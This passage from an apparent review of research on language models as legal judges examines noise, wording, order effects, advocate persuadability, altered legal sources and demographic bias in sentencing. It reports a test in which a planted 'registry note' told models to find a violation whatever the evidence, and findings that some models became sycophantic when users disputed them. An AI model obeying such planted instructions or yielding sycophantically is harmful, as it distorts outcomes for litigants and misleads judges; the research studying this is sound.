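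Newer models were not significantly more consistent than older ones. Larger models were somewhat less consistent than smaller ones, but the evidence was weak, and a comparison of 15 models could easily miss a real trend. More capable models may even respond to irrelevant details that weaker ones overlook. *Judge AI* (2026) offers a hint of this, since several newer models, unlike an older one, reacted to how sympathetic a party was, although the effect varied between models.

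Thirteen models were also tested at a temperature of 1, and their inconsistency ranged from 27.8% to 83.7%, with an average of 67%. Amazon's Nova Lite went from 18.6% to 83.7%, while Gemini Flash 1.5 rose only from 13.4% to 27.8%. Most of the increase is presumably chance, because the kinds of cases and the altered facts were the same, and raising the temperature makes a model's output more random without changing what it has learned about groups such as farmers or Buddhists.

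### Noise and sensitivity in one number

Chance can account for much of the measure at a temperature of 1, but JudiFair's formula cannot show how much it accounts for at 0, because it has no baseline from repeated runs. A burglar who gets 24 months when described as a worker and 26 as a farmer might also have got 26 as a worker on a second run. Hu and colleagues ran each query three times in a pilot of 420 queries, but they did this to check that their prompt worked and did not report how often the repeated answers differed.

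Medical research suggests how large the baseline might be. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of six models making clinical decisions, in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. It also cites tests of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. The two ranges overlap, so some of those gender effects could in principle be entirely noise. JudiFair's median of 17.3% also falls within the range for unchanged prompts.

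However, JudiFair's inconsistency is unlikely to be all noise. Random changes would not favor one direction, but Hu and colleagues found more one-sided shifts than chance would explain in 14 of the 15 models. The models' answers are also very short, which gives rounding errors less room to build up and change the conclusion. The models probably do react to some irrelevant facts, but less often than the inconsistency figure suggests.

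The source of the variation may not matter much to the defendant, because two extra months are just as arbitrary whether they come from a busy server or from his job. It does matter to anyone trying to fix the problem, because repeating the question can average out noise but won't remove a consistent effect of the word "farmer".

The formula has two further weaknesses. First, it appears to count every change equally, whatever its size. If one model moves from 24 months to 25 in 20% of burglary files, and another moves from 24 months to 144 in 10% of them, the first scores worse, even though its average change over all files is a fifth of a month and the second's is a full year. Second, the formula would favour a model that answers only in whole years over one that answers to the nearest month, because a whole-year answer wouldn't change until an influence was big enough to add or remove a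 year.

The other weakness affects labels with more than two values. If a judgment counts as changed whenever any of its versions differs from another, labels with more values will look more influential even if the model ignores them. Suppose a model gives its usual sentence 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time, at random. Two runs will differ 18% of the time. The label for a judge's religion has four values, and four runs will include both sentences 34% of the time. The definition does not make clear whether Hu and colleagues counted changes this way.

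### Subtracting the repeat baseline

The obvious correction is to measure the baseline and subtract it from the change rate. Suppose the clerk has 1,000 burglary files and asks the model only whether each defendant should go to prison. The clerk first submits every file twice, unchanged, and the two answers differ for 140 files. The clerk then submits each file once with "group A" and once with "group B", and the answers differ for 200 files. The baseline is 14% and the change rate is 20%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference of 6 percentage points.

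With 1,000 files, the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points either way, so the model probably reacts to ethnicity. With 100 files and the same percentages, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide for the clerk to draw that conclusion.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use this subtraction to measure how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a request. They submit each item under two wordings and then resubmit it with the wording unchanged. The score is the share of matching answers across wordings minus the share across repeats. A negative score means that rewording a request changes the answer more often than repeating it does.

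It is tempting to conclude that ethnicity changed the outcome for 6% of the burglars, but that only follows if the model is steady. *Instability Floors* (2026), which deals with medical decisions, points out that the excess over the baseline measures only the square of the effect. The algebra is short. Let *p* be the chance of prison for the group A copy of a file and *q* the chance for the group B copy. One answer from each copy will differ with probability

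*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two answers from the same copy differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for group A and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for group B. The average of these is the baseline:

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the baseline from the change rate leaves (*p* − *q*)².

If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1. The square is then 1 for a file where ethnicity reverses the answer and 0 for every other file, so the excess equals the share of files affected. But if the model's answers vary, the excess can understate the effect of ethnicity. If the chance of prison is 50% for group A and 60% for group B, the change rate is 50% and the baseline is 49%. The excess is only one percentage point, even though the model recommends prison for ten more people in every hundred because of their ethnicity.

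The problem gets worse if the clerk saves money by measuring the baseline only on the group A copies. That baseline is 50%, the same as the change rate, so the excess is zero. A low excess therefore doesn't rule out bias, which the clerk would have found here by counting how many defendants in each group go to prison.

The clerk's 6 points therefore have several possible explanations. Ethnicity may reverse the answer every time in 60 files, or it may move the chance of prison by 50 points in 240 files, since 240 times the square of one half is also 60. To tell these apart, the clerk would need to run both copies of each file many times.

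The simple subtraction can mislead in practice too when a model is noisy. In the rating task, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under two wordings 61.6% of the time, less often than Llama 3 8B, which did so 66.8% of the time. On repeated requests, DeepSeek agreed with itself 67.0% of the time and Llama 100%. Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second, rewording seems to lower agreement by only 5.4 points for DeepSeek and by 33.2 for Llama. DeepSeek looks about six times as robust, mainly because its agreement was already so low when the wording stayed the same.

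Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by not interpreting a score when a model agrees with its own repeated answers less than 90% of the time. They adopted the rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered that agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire effect. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it makes their largest effect look bigger (18.1 points instead of 15.8). Even so, some rule like this seems necessary, because every JudiFair model changed its answer more than a quarter of the time at a temperature of 1. If most of that was noise, hardly any of them would meet the 90% cut-off.

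### Measuring a baseline for court cases

A proper baseline requires more runs but no new cases. *Instability Floors* recommends running every version of a case several times and mixing the versions in random order. The order matters because server load can change during the day and affect the answers. If the clerk ran all the group A files in the morning and all the group B files in the afternoon, a difference caused by server load could look like a reaction to ethnicity.

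Each kind of decision should also have its own baseline. In the clinical study that Young and Matthews cite, one system changed its answer on repetition 2.2% of the time when asked whether to send a patient to intensive care, and 17.9% of the time when asked whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. A court would want separate baselines for guilt, the choice between prison and a lighter sentence, and the number of months. With a single average, steady verdicts on guilt could make the sentences look steadier than they are.

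Repeating a random sample of 1,000 JudiFair texts would cost far less than repeating all 177,100, and would estimate a baseline of about 14% to within roughly 2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a baseline of 3% from one of 15%, which would have very different implications for a model that changes its answer on 17% of altered cases.

The temperature in the test should match the temperature in use. Most of JudiFair's published results are for a temperature of 0, but a judge who opens an ordinary chatbot will usually get answers with some randomness. For example, a model that answers with a single word might have a 49% chance of answering "prison" when the burglar belongs to group A and a 51% chance when he belongs to group B. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more likely word, so it answers "prison" for every burglar in group B and for none in group A. At a temperature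 of 1, the gap between the groups is only 2 percentage points, and two answers to the same case differ about half the time, whether or not the defendant's group is changed between them.

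## Wording, order of argument and the advocate's skill

A clerk asking a model about the burglary could type "Should this man go to prison?" or "Is prison the right sentence for this man?" The two questions mean the same thing, and no law makes the outcome depend on which one the clerk types. The order of the prosecution's and defence's arguments in the file should not matter either. It is less clear whether the quality of each lawyer's writing should matter, because a judge ought to respond to a good argument. None of these differences changes the facts or the law, and some of them arise in every case a court hears.

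### Rewording the question

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether rewording a question changes a model's verdict on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave five fairly small models 30 cases each and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then asked again, paraphrasing the question but keeping the facts and the article the same. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed.

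For comparison, they also kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. This is a different legal question, so the verdict should sometimes change. In their example, prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent may have violated Article 8, but they have not clearly tortured anyone.

| Model | Verdicts that changed when the question was reworded | Verdicts that changed when Article 3 replaced Article 8 |
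|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Rewording changed roughly two verdicts for every five that changed when the article changed, which is a lot for an edit no lawyer would think important. Sadhu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the columns as evidence that the models respond to the law and not just to any change in the text. Both readings are fair, but the numbers are small. A rate of 13.8% is four verdicts out of 29, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 30%, and some of those four might have changed if the same text had been run again.

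The right-hand column is hard to interpret on its own, because the verdict should stay the same if the state violated neither article. A better test uses only cases where the two correct answers differ. Sadhu and colleagues ran one on confidentiality agreements, asking whether a contract imposed one obligation and whether it imposed a different one. In the 12 cases per model where the correct answer changed with the obligation, the models changed theirs only 50.0% to 66.7% of the time. A model that changes its answer too readily when the wording changes can therefore still fail to change it when the legal question does.

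The same audit gives some support to the worry about instructions hidden in court documents. The researchers added a fake "registry note" to the facts, which told the model to find a violation whatever the evidence. The five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. These figures overstate the note's effect, because half of the sample were real violations, which a model might have found without the note. Compared with the model's verdict on the unaltered file, the note changed the outcome in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases.

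### Four advocates and twenty judges

Two lawyers' arguments for the same side of an appeal can differ far more than two phrasings of a question. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures the persuadability of models acting as judges, meaning how far their decisions depend on which advocate wrote the arguments when the case stays the same.

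They took 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and used summaries like those Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had made for their 500 appeals. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, for a total of 1,200. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the legal question. For the rest, it also saw a summary of what the real lawyers had argued.

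In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. It had to reason step by step and name a winner on the last line. Occasionally the name seemed to contradict the reasoning. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, decided about 24,000 trials in total. Each advocate's side was chosen at random, so an advocate could not keep winning just by having the better case.

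For a pair of advocates, the formula is

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of wins for each advocate and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's win rate. For the overall score, Suttle and Lillis add up the gaps between wins for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

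The overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The paper reports that the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, although the highest score in its table works out at 70%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials. The top figure came from trials judged by a DeepSeek model, where the strongest advocate won 105 and lost 11. This is alarming for anyone who would have to argue against a better-funded opponent before that judge.

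The formula slightly inflates low scores. It ignores which advocate is ahead, so a chance lead for either one raises the score. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would still score about 0.04 on average. Every judge's score was statistically significant, so luck alone doesn't explain the results, but a score of 0.08 overstates the effect.

### Which argument comes first

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis went back to the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

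Some of these changes came from a consistent preference for one position. Suttle and Lillis count eight judges with a significant preference, but their table supports only seven. It shows the eighth, a Gemini model, choosing the first party 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Two of the seven favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second. Mistral Small had the strongest preference and chose the first party only 35% of the time. Because the direction varies by model, a lawyer who wanted to exploit the preference would need to know which model the court was using.

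Other judges changed many verdicts without favouring either position overall. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, changed 58% of its verdicts on its lowest reasoning setting, yet it chose the first party 51% of the time. Counting only how often each position won would not have revealed these changes.

Some of these changes in verdict may be ordinary variation between runs. Suttle and Lillis also ran the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and the judges gave their usual answer 71% to 97% of the time. They conclude that order matters well beyond this variation for almost every judge, but the comparison overstates the evidence, because a model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time can still differ between two runs in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time and changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order changed, so its result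 could be entirely noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning could differ between two runs in up to 6% of cases but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed, so order very probably does matter for that model. Repeating the same two arguments in the same order would have given a cleaner baseline.

### When low persuadability is a bad sign

A court has to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if nothing either side argues could change the outcome, so the judge with the lowest persuadability score isn't necessarily the best. Suttle and Lillis describe a tension in the job, because a judge must be open to argument and still reach his or her own decision. They decline to name a correct score, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

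The score also can't distinguish a judge that works out the answer independently from one that answers at random or always sides with whoever comes first, because all of them score close to zero. To tell them apart, Suttle and Lillis ran a one-sided test. The judge first decided each case without arguments, then received the case afresh with a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The table compares seven of the judges.

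| Judge | Overall persuadability | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 38% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.110 | 11% | 7% |
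| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 26% | 93% |

A one-sided argument swayed GPT-5-nano 82% of the time, although its low score in the first column makes it look like the most independent judge. The score is probably low because the model finds two opposing arguments about equally convincing and chooses between them almost at random. Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Gemini have similar scores, but theirs seem to reflect actual independence, since a one-sided argument rarely swayed them.

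Even that steadiness depends on the set-up. In another version, the model judge saw its own first decision, followed by a user's message arguing for the other side. GPT-5.1 became harder to persuade, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 became easier to persuade, going from 11% to 55%, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, which went from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A judge who disputes a chatbot's answer is much closer to this version of the test than to a hearing with two advocates.

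Older models behaved similarly on constitutional law. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, put the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models largely agreed, which might reassure a judge who consulted both. But when Coan and Surden added standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce, both models reversed themselves every time.

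### Legal content or style

The judge is doing its job if the better advocate wins by finding a legal point that the other missed, but not if that advocate wins by writing smoother prose. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of telling these apart and found weak signs of both.

Their most direct experiment had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other. Only one copy had seen the summary of the real lawyers' arguments, so legal content varied while style stayed roughly constant. Across two advocates and four judges, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If the summary made no difference, this would happen by luck once in 256 tries. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the match-ups share the same 15 cases and only two advocates. The effect was also small, and clear in just one of the eight match-ups.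 Legal content therefore has some influence, but giving the weaker advocate the best arguments from the real case still left it well behind the stronger one.

Suttle and Lillis also found that persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models presumably have more knowledge of American law than of Irish law, and Suttle and Lillis take the result as a hint that model judges respond to substance when they have enough knowledge to recognise it. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference may come from the particular cases. One could also equally have predicted that a judge with more legal knowledge would be harder to persuade.

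Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than they would have by guessing, so their judgments were not much help in deciding which arguments deserved to win. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently ranked its arguments least persuasive, so the model judges were responding to something that these two readers didn't value.

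The number of arguments a side makes may also matter. All four Qwen judges favoured the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards the side that made fewer. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose. But lawyers often argue from purpose when the text is against them and their case is already weak, so this difference doesn't mean advocates should avoid such arguments.

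### Official-looking sources that are wrong

A litigant can also influence a judge through the legal sources they submit. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one. Seven models answered them without documents, then with the correct legal texts, and then with altered texts. The alterations changed, for example, when a rule took effect or what exceptions it had, but never stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

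Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the correct texts and 14.0% with the altered ones. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the false texts were leading the model to wrong answers, including on many questions it could answer from memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B answered 53.9% correctly from memory, but about 36% when the researchers had altered only a fifth of the text.

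This is a slightly unfair test of judgment. Courts are supposed to follow the text of the law over their recollection of it, and a human lawyer given a convincingly altered regulation would often get the answer wrong too. Unlike these models, however, the lawyer could look up the official version. Someone therefore has to check the sources before giving them to a model.

Molfetta and colleagues also draw two broader conclusions that their figures support less well: that larger models are worse at resisting false authority, and that law is more vulnerable than medicine. The largest downloadable model they tested scored 13.4% with altered texts, against 31.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But within the Qwen family the larger model resisted slightly better, and the two GPT-OSS models performed almost identically despite a sixfold difference in size. On medical exam questions with misleading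 notes, four of the seven models did even worse than they had on law. Most of the contrast between the two fields comes from the GPT-OSS models, which did far better in medicine, scoring over 50%.

### Public anger in labour disputes

A count of angry social media comments is clearly not a legal source. For their test of public pressure on Chinese labour disputes, Xie and colleagues collected about 310,000 comments from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and sorted them by topic and mood. Most were negative, including 86% of those about legal relations between workers and employers.

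Xie and colleagues then gave five models 10,000 real disputes about unpaid wages and similar claims, with the court's reasoning and decision removed. In the first round, the model had to decide strictly by labour law. In the second, the prompt included statistics about public opinion, such as the number of comments on a topic and the share that were negative. For each case they calculated

relative gap = (model's award − court's award) / court's award

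If the court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model 15,000, the gap is 50%. The average gap grew for every model.

| Model | Average gap, law only | Average gap, with public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4 9B | 126% | 146% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 78% |

The models were already far too generous without any public pressure. Farui-plus, a Chinese model for legal work, did worst once the statistics appeared, so specialising in law did not protect it.

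A few small awards can dominate the averages. If a court awarded 100 yuan and the model 100,000, that case would add about 10 percentage points to the average over all 10,000 cases. This may be why farui-plus's gap for cleaners, labourers and other elementary workers rose from 37% to 1,568%, while its gap for service and sales workers fell from 416% to 66%. Xie and colleagues also write that the opinion data "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt. If that context contained anything useful, losing it could have caused part of the change. A third round with equally irrelevant but neutral statistics, such as weather data, would have shown how much of the increase was due to public anger.

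### The dispute over interpreting legal texts

Some judges have asked chatbots what a word means, which is a narrower question than who should win. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom was considering whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether the installation counted as landscaping, and it answered that it could. The court decided the case on other grounds, but he wrote separately to suggest that judges consider using such tools. In a later case about whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" her, he asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The definitions varied in wording but agreed that restraint required tangible force. The court still applied the longer sentence for physical restraint.

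Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two law professors, made the fullest case for the practice in a 2024 article called *Generative Interpretation*. They argue that because models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, their answers may reflect common usage better than a dictionary or a judge's intuition does. Judges can already choose among dictionaries without explaining why, whereas a judge who uses a model can publish the exact question and answer. Using a model is also cheap, while a proper survey of how people understand a contract costs too much for most disputes. If both parties can consult the same model beforehand, they may settle. Arbel and Hoffman want models to assist judges, not replace them, and claim the method is good enough for courts that can't afford anything better.

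*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, replied in January 2026 that language models are not yet fit for judicial chambers, after rerunning the defenders' examples. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. That model is no longer available, and its successor, given the same text, favoured "first" by more than two to one.

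The successor's own answers were also inconsistent. The word "first" was twice as likely as "second" when the answer began "the … filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" when it began "the date of the … filing". Turning the question into multiple choice removed this problem, but the model then picked option A almost regardless of what option A was. The answer to the trampoline question changed too, with ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 answering that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. That answer depended on small chance differences in the wording of the definition the model had just written. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as landscaping as not.

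Grimmelman and colleagues call this a reliability gap, and they argue that closing it would leave a second problem, because even a perfectly stable answer would be useful only if it measured what ordinary readers understand. They give the example of a large, careful survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers to estimate the sun's temperature, which could produce a very consistent result and still be the wrong way to measure it.

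In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested both problems on a larger scale, using 138 short insurance disputes that 1,338 Americans had already judged. One dispute, for example, was whether a damaged satnav counts as a car "accessory". The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, so a consistent reader would reverse the answer. The models often reached very different conclusions after slight changes of format. Their judgments matched the human ones moderately at best, and only for some models and some wordings. Purushothama and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five disputes that Hoffman and Arbel had used, and also found that the answers varied considerably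 with wording.

The defenders have some good replies. The reruns used GPT-3.5 and other models that are now several generations old, and Grimmelman and colleagues themselves found GPT-4 less biased toward option A. Both camps agree that a judge should ask the model many times, and one who also varied the wording would at least find out when the answer was unstable. Dictionaries and judges aren't perfectly reliable either, so showing that a model is unreliable doesn't prove that it is worse than the alternative.

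For now, though, the critics have the stronger argument about how judges have used these tools. Newsom got his thirty answers by repeating one question, which can't show how different wording would have changed them. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a discretionary choice removed from one stage of a decision moves to another. In the prenuptial case, a judge who made the model complete a single sentence would get a definite answer about which filing counted, but the judge's choice of sentence would largely have determined that answer.

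## Measuring bias for or against a group

A model's answers can change easily without favouring any group, so inconsistency alone doesn't show bias. Hu and colleagues test in two stages whether the changes have a consistent direction. First they run a regression for each of JudiFair's 65 labels to see whether changing that label alone tends to lengthen or shorten the sentence. Then they count the labels that seem to have an effect and test whether chance could have produced so many.

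### Comparing each case with itself

Suppose a model sentences three defendants twice, once described as men and once as women. The burglar gets 24 months both times and a fraudster gets 120 both times, but a robber gets 60 months as a man and 54 as a woman. The sentences for the three crimes are so far apart that a comparison of "all men" with "all women" would struggle to detect a difference of 6 months. A fixed-effect regression avoids this by giving each case its own baseline, so that only differences between versions of the same case count:

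ln(sentence + 1) = *γ* + *α* × treated + *β*(case) + *ε*

Here "treated" is 1 for the female version and 0 for the male version, the reference. The term *β*(case) is the baseline for that case, *γ* is a constant and *ε* is what the other terms don't explain. The bias is *α*. When every case has both versions, *α* is the average change in the logarithm. For the robber, that change is ln 55 − ln 61, or −0.104. For the other two cases it is zero, so *α* is −0.035, meaning women get about 3.4% less. A label with three values has two such coefficients, each comparing one value with the reference.

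Taking the logarithm of sentence length stops a few very long sentences from dominating, since a 10% increase counts the same for a burglar's sentence as for a murderer's. Hu and colleagues add 1 to the number of months first because zero has no logarithm. A change from 0 to 6 months then raises the logarithm by 1.95, as much as 43 cases that each rise by 0.045. A handful of defendants on the border between prison and no prison could therefore largely determine a coefficient.

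The regression must also estimate how uncertain *α* is. The 3,300 answers, from three versions of each of 1,100 judgments, aren't independent, because a strange detail in one judgment can affect the answers to all three versions. Hu and colleagues therefore cluster the standard errors by case, which allows for correlation between answers within a case. Without this step, they could mistake the effect of a few peculiar judgments for a general pattern.

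Researchers studying real judgments can't compare sentences for two copies of the same case, so *Equality before the Law* (2021) proposed another measure, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient. The method divides Chinese cases by a feature such as gender, region or race and trains a separate prediction program on each group. The coefficient measures how much the programs' predictions differ for the same case. In simulations with a known amount of inconsistency, its correlation with the true amount was at least 0.94. The coefficient doesn't show which group gets longer sentences, because it measures only the size of the differences. It is also harder to interpret than a JudiFair coefficient, because two groups of real cases can differ in ways that the case descriptions leave out.

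### What a coefficient means in months

Qwen2.5 72B has a coefficient of −0.045 for the label "female". If the male version of a case gets 60 months, the female version gets about 61 × e^(−0.045) − 1 = 57.3 months, which is 2.7 months less. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B, from the same family, is biased in the opposite direction. Its coefficient is +0.104, which adds about 6.7 months.

These figures are averages, and few defendants may see a change close to them. Qwen2.5 72B changed its answer in about 14% of cases for a typical label. If that rate held for gender and every change favoured women, a woman whose sentence changed would get about 19 months less on a 60-month sentence, while the other 86% would see no change. In practice some changes probably go the other way, so individual changes could be larger.

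The main regression also leaves out life and death sentences because they aren't measured in months. This omission is serious if changing a fact moves someone from 15 years to life. To check, Hu and colleagues counted life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. The number of biased labels hardly changed, staying at 39 for Microsoft's Phi 4 and falling from 12 to 11 for LFM 40B.

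### How many significant results would luck produce?

Each regression gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a shift at least this large if the fact had no effect. Hu and colleagues call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.1. Even an unbiased model would give a significant result in about one test in ten, so a few significant results don't show that a model is biased.

JudiFair's 65 labels have 161 values. One value of each label is the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons, and an unbiased model should produce about 9.6 significant ones. The binomial test gives the probability of at least *k* significant results out of *N*, when each has a probability *τ* of being significant by chance:

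P(at least *k*) = sum over *l* from *k* to *N* of C(*N*, *l*) × *τ*^*l* × (1 − *τ*)^(*N* − *l*)

C(*N*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* results out of *N*. (Hu and colleagues' formula has an undefined *L* in place of the last *N*. Xue and colleagues give the correct version in the paper on their JustEva toolkit.) For LFM 40B, *k* is 12 and the probability is 0.25, so luck could easily explain its result. The probability falls below 0.05 only when a model has at least 16 significant comparisons.

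Labels and values are easy to confuse in the results. Hu and colleagues describe their "Bias No." column as a count of biased label values, but it matches the number of biased labels. Qwen2.5 72B has 30 in that column and 37 significant values in the detailed list. The difference matters for a borderline model such as LFM 40B. Treating its 12 as 12 labels out of 65, each with a 10% chance, would lower the probability to 0.026 and make the model look biased.

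That calculation would be wrong, because a label with several values has several chances to come out significant. A judge's religion has three comparisons, so if they are independent, at least one will reach the threshold by chance 27% of the time. Across all 65 labels, about 9 should come out significant by chance. LFM 40B's 12 significant labels are therefore unremarkable, but Phi 4's 39 are far more than chance would produce.

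The test shows that a model has more biases than chance would produce, but not which of them are real. The 15 models averaged 26 biased labels each, and up to a third of those might be flukes. A single coefficient with a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence, especially if a newspaper picks it from a long list because it is striking.

### Which facts changed the sentence

At a temperature of 0, all 15 models except LFM 40B had significantly more biases than chance would explain. The counts for the other 14 ranged from 19 labels for Mistral Small 3 to 39 for Phi 4. Newer models were no less biased than older ones, and neither size nor country of origin made a clear difference. All the models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, so the comparison is only weak evidence about current ones.

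The table shows four coefficients converted into months for 11 of the models, assuming a 60-month sentence for the reference version. The references are a male defendant, a Han Chinese defendant, a defendant with a million yuan in savings and a primary court. A dash means the result was not significant at the 10% level.

| Model | Female defendant | Ethnic minority defendant | Defendant with no savings | High court |
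|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| GLM 4 Flash | +3.4 | −5.3 | −6.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −2.7 | – | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.7 | −6.4 | – | +1.9 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +7.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | – | +5.8 |
| Phi 4 | −1.8 | – | −3.8 | +4.1 |
| LFM 7B | – | +2.4 | +5.1 | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | – | – | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +4.9 | −8.0 | −7.3 | +3.0 |
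| DeepSeek R1 32B | +4.6 | −7.8 | – | +4.0 |

Court level has the most consistent effect. Ten of these models gave longer sentences when a high court heard the case, and none gave shorter ones. Pretrial restrictions on the defendant, such as detention, also lengthened sentences in most models, by up to about 6 months, although DeepSeek R1 gave shorter ones. Court level and pretrial restrictions are both clues to how serious the crime was, so their effects are weaker evidence of unfairness than the effects of gender or ethnicity.

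The effect of wealth is more surprising. In eight of the nine models with a significant result, a defendant with no savings got a shorter sentence than one with a million yuan (the eight include Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, which is not in the table). But sentences were also shorter when the victim had no savings, in six of the eight models where the victim's savings mattered, and sympathy for the poor doesn't explain that. Both results might occur because a million yuan in either person's account suggests a bigger theft or fraud. Running the wealth labels on assaults alone would help to test this, since the victim's savings have little to do with how serious an assault is.

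In Hu and colleagues' results, women got longer sentences in six of the nine models with a significant gender effect, counting Gemini Flash 1.5 8B again. This might partly reflect files in which a "female" defendant still has a man's name and a wife. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that when gender matters, women generally get more lenient sentences, as earlier research found for human decision-makers, and they conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. Their results are hardly evidence that the models copy leniency towards women.

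Their other example is household registration. They cite research on Chinese courts punishing rural migrants more severely, and report that the label tends to increase the models' sentences too. But JudiFair's label compares local defendants with defendants from another province, without saying whether either are rural. In the detailed results, being from another province raised the sentence in two models and lowered it in two. The models may well have learned some biases from court records, but these two examples don't establish that.

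### Do personal characteristics matter most?

Hu and colleagues report that demographic labels, such as gender or religion, show much more bias than non-demographic ones. The detailed lists for the 11 models in the table support a weaker version of this claim. About 45% of tests on demographic labels found at least one significant value, compared with 37% of tests on other labels. Part of that gap arises because demographic labels tend to have more values, and so more chances for one to look significant. By chance alone, about 15% of tests on demographic labels and 12% of the others would find at least one.

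The judge's characteristics account for most of the remaining gap. In those 11 models, 75% of the tests on judge labels were significant, compared with 46% of those on defendant labels. Without the judge labels, the share of significant tests on demographic labels falls to 39%, barely above the 37% for non-demographic ones.

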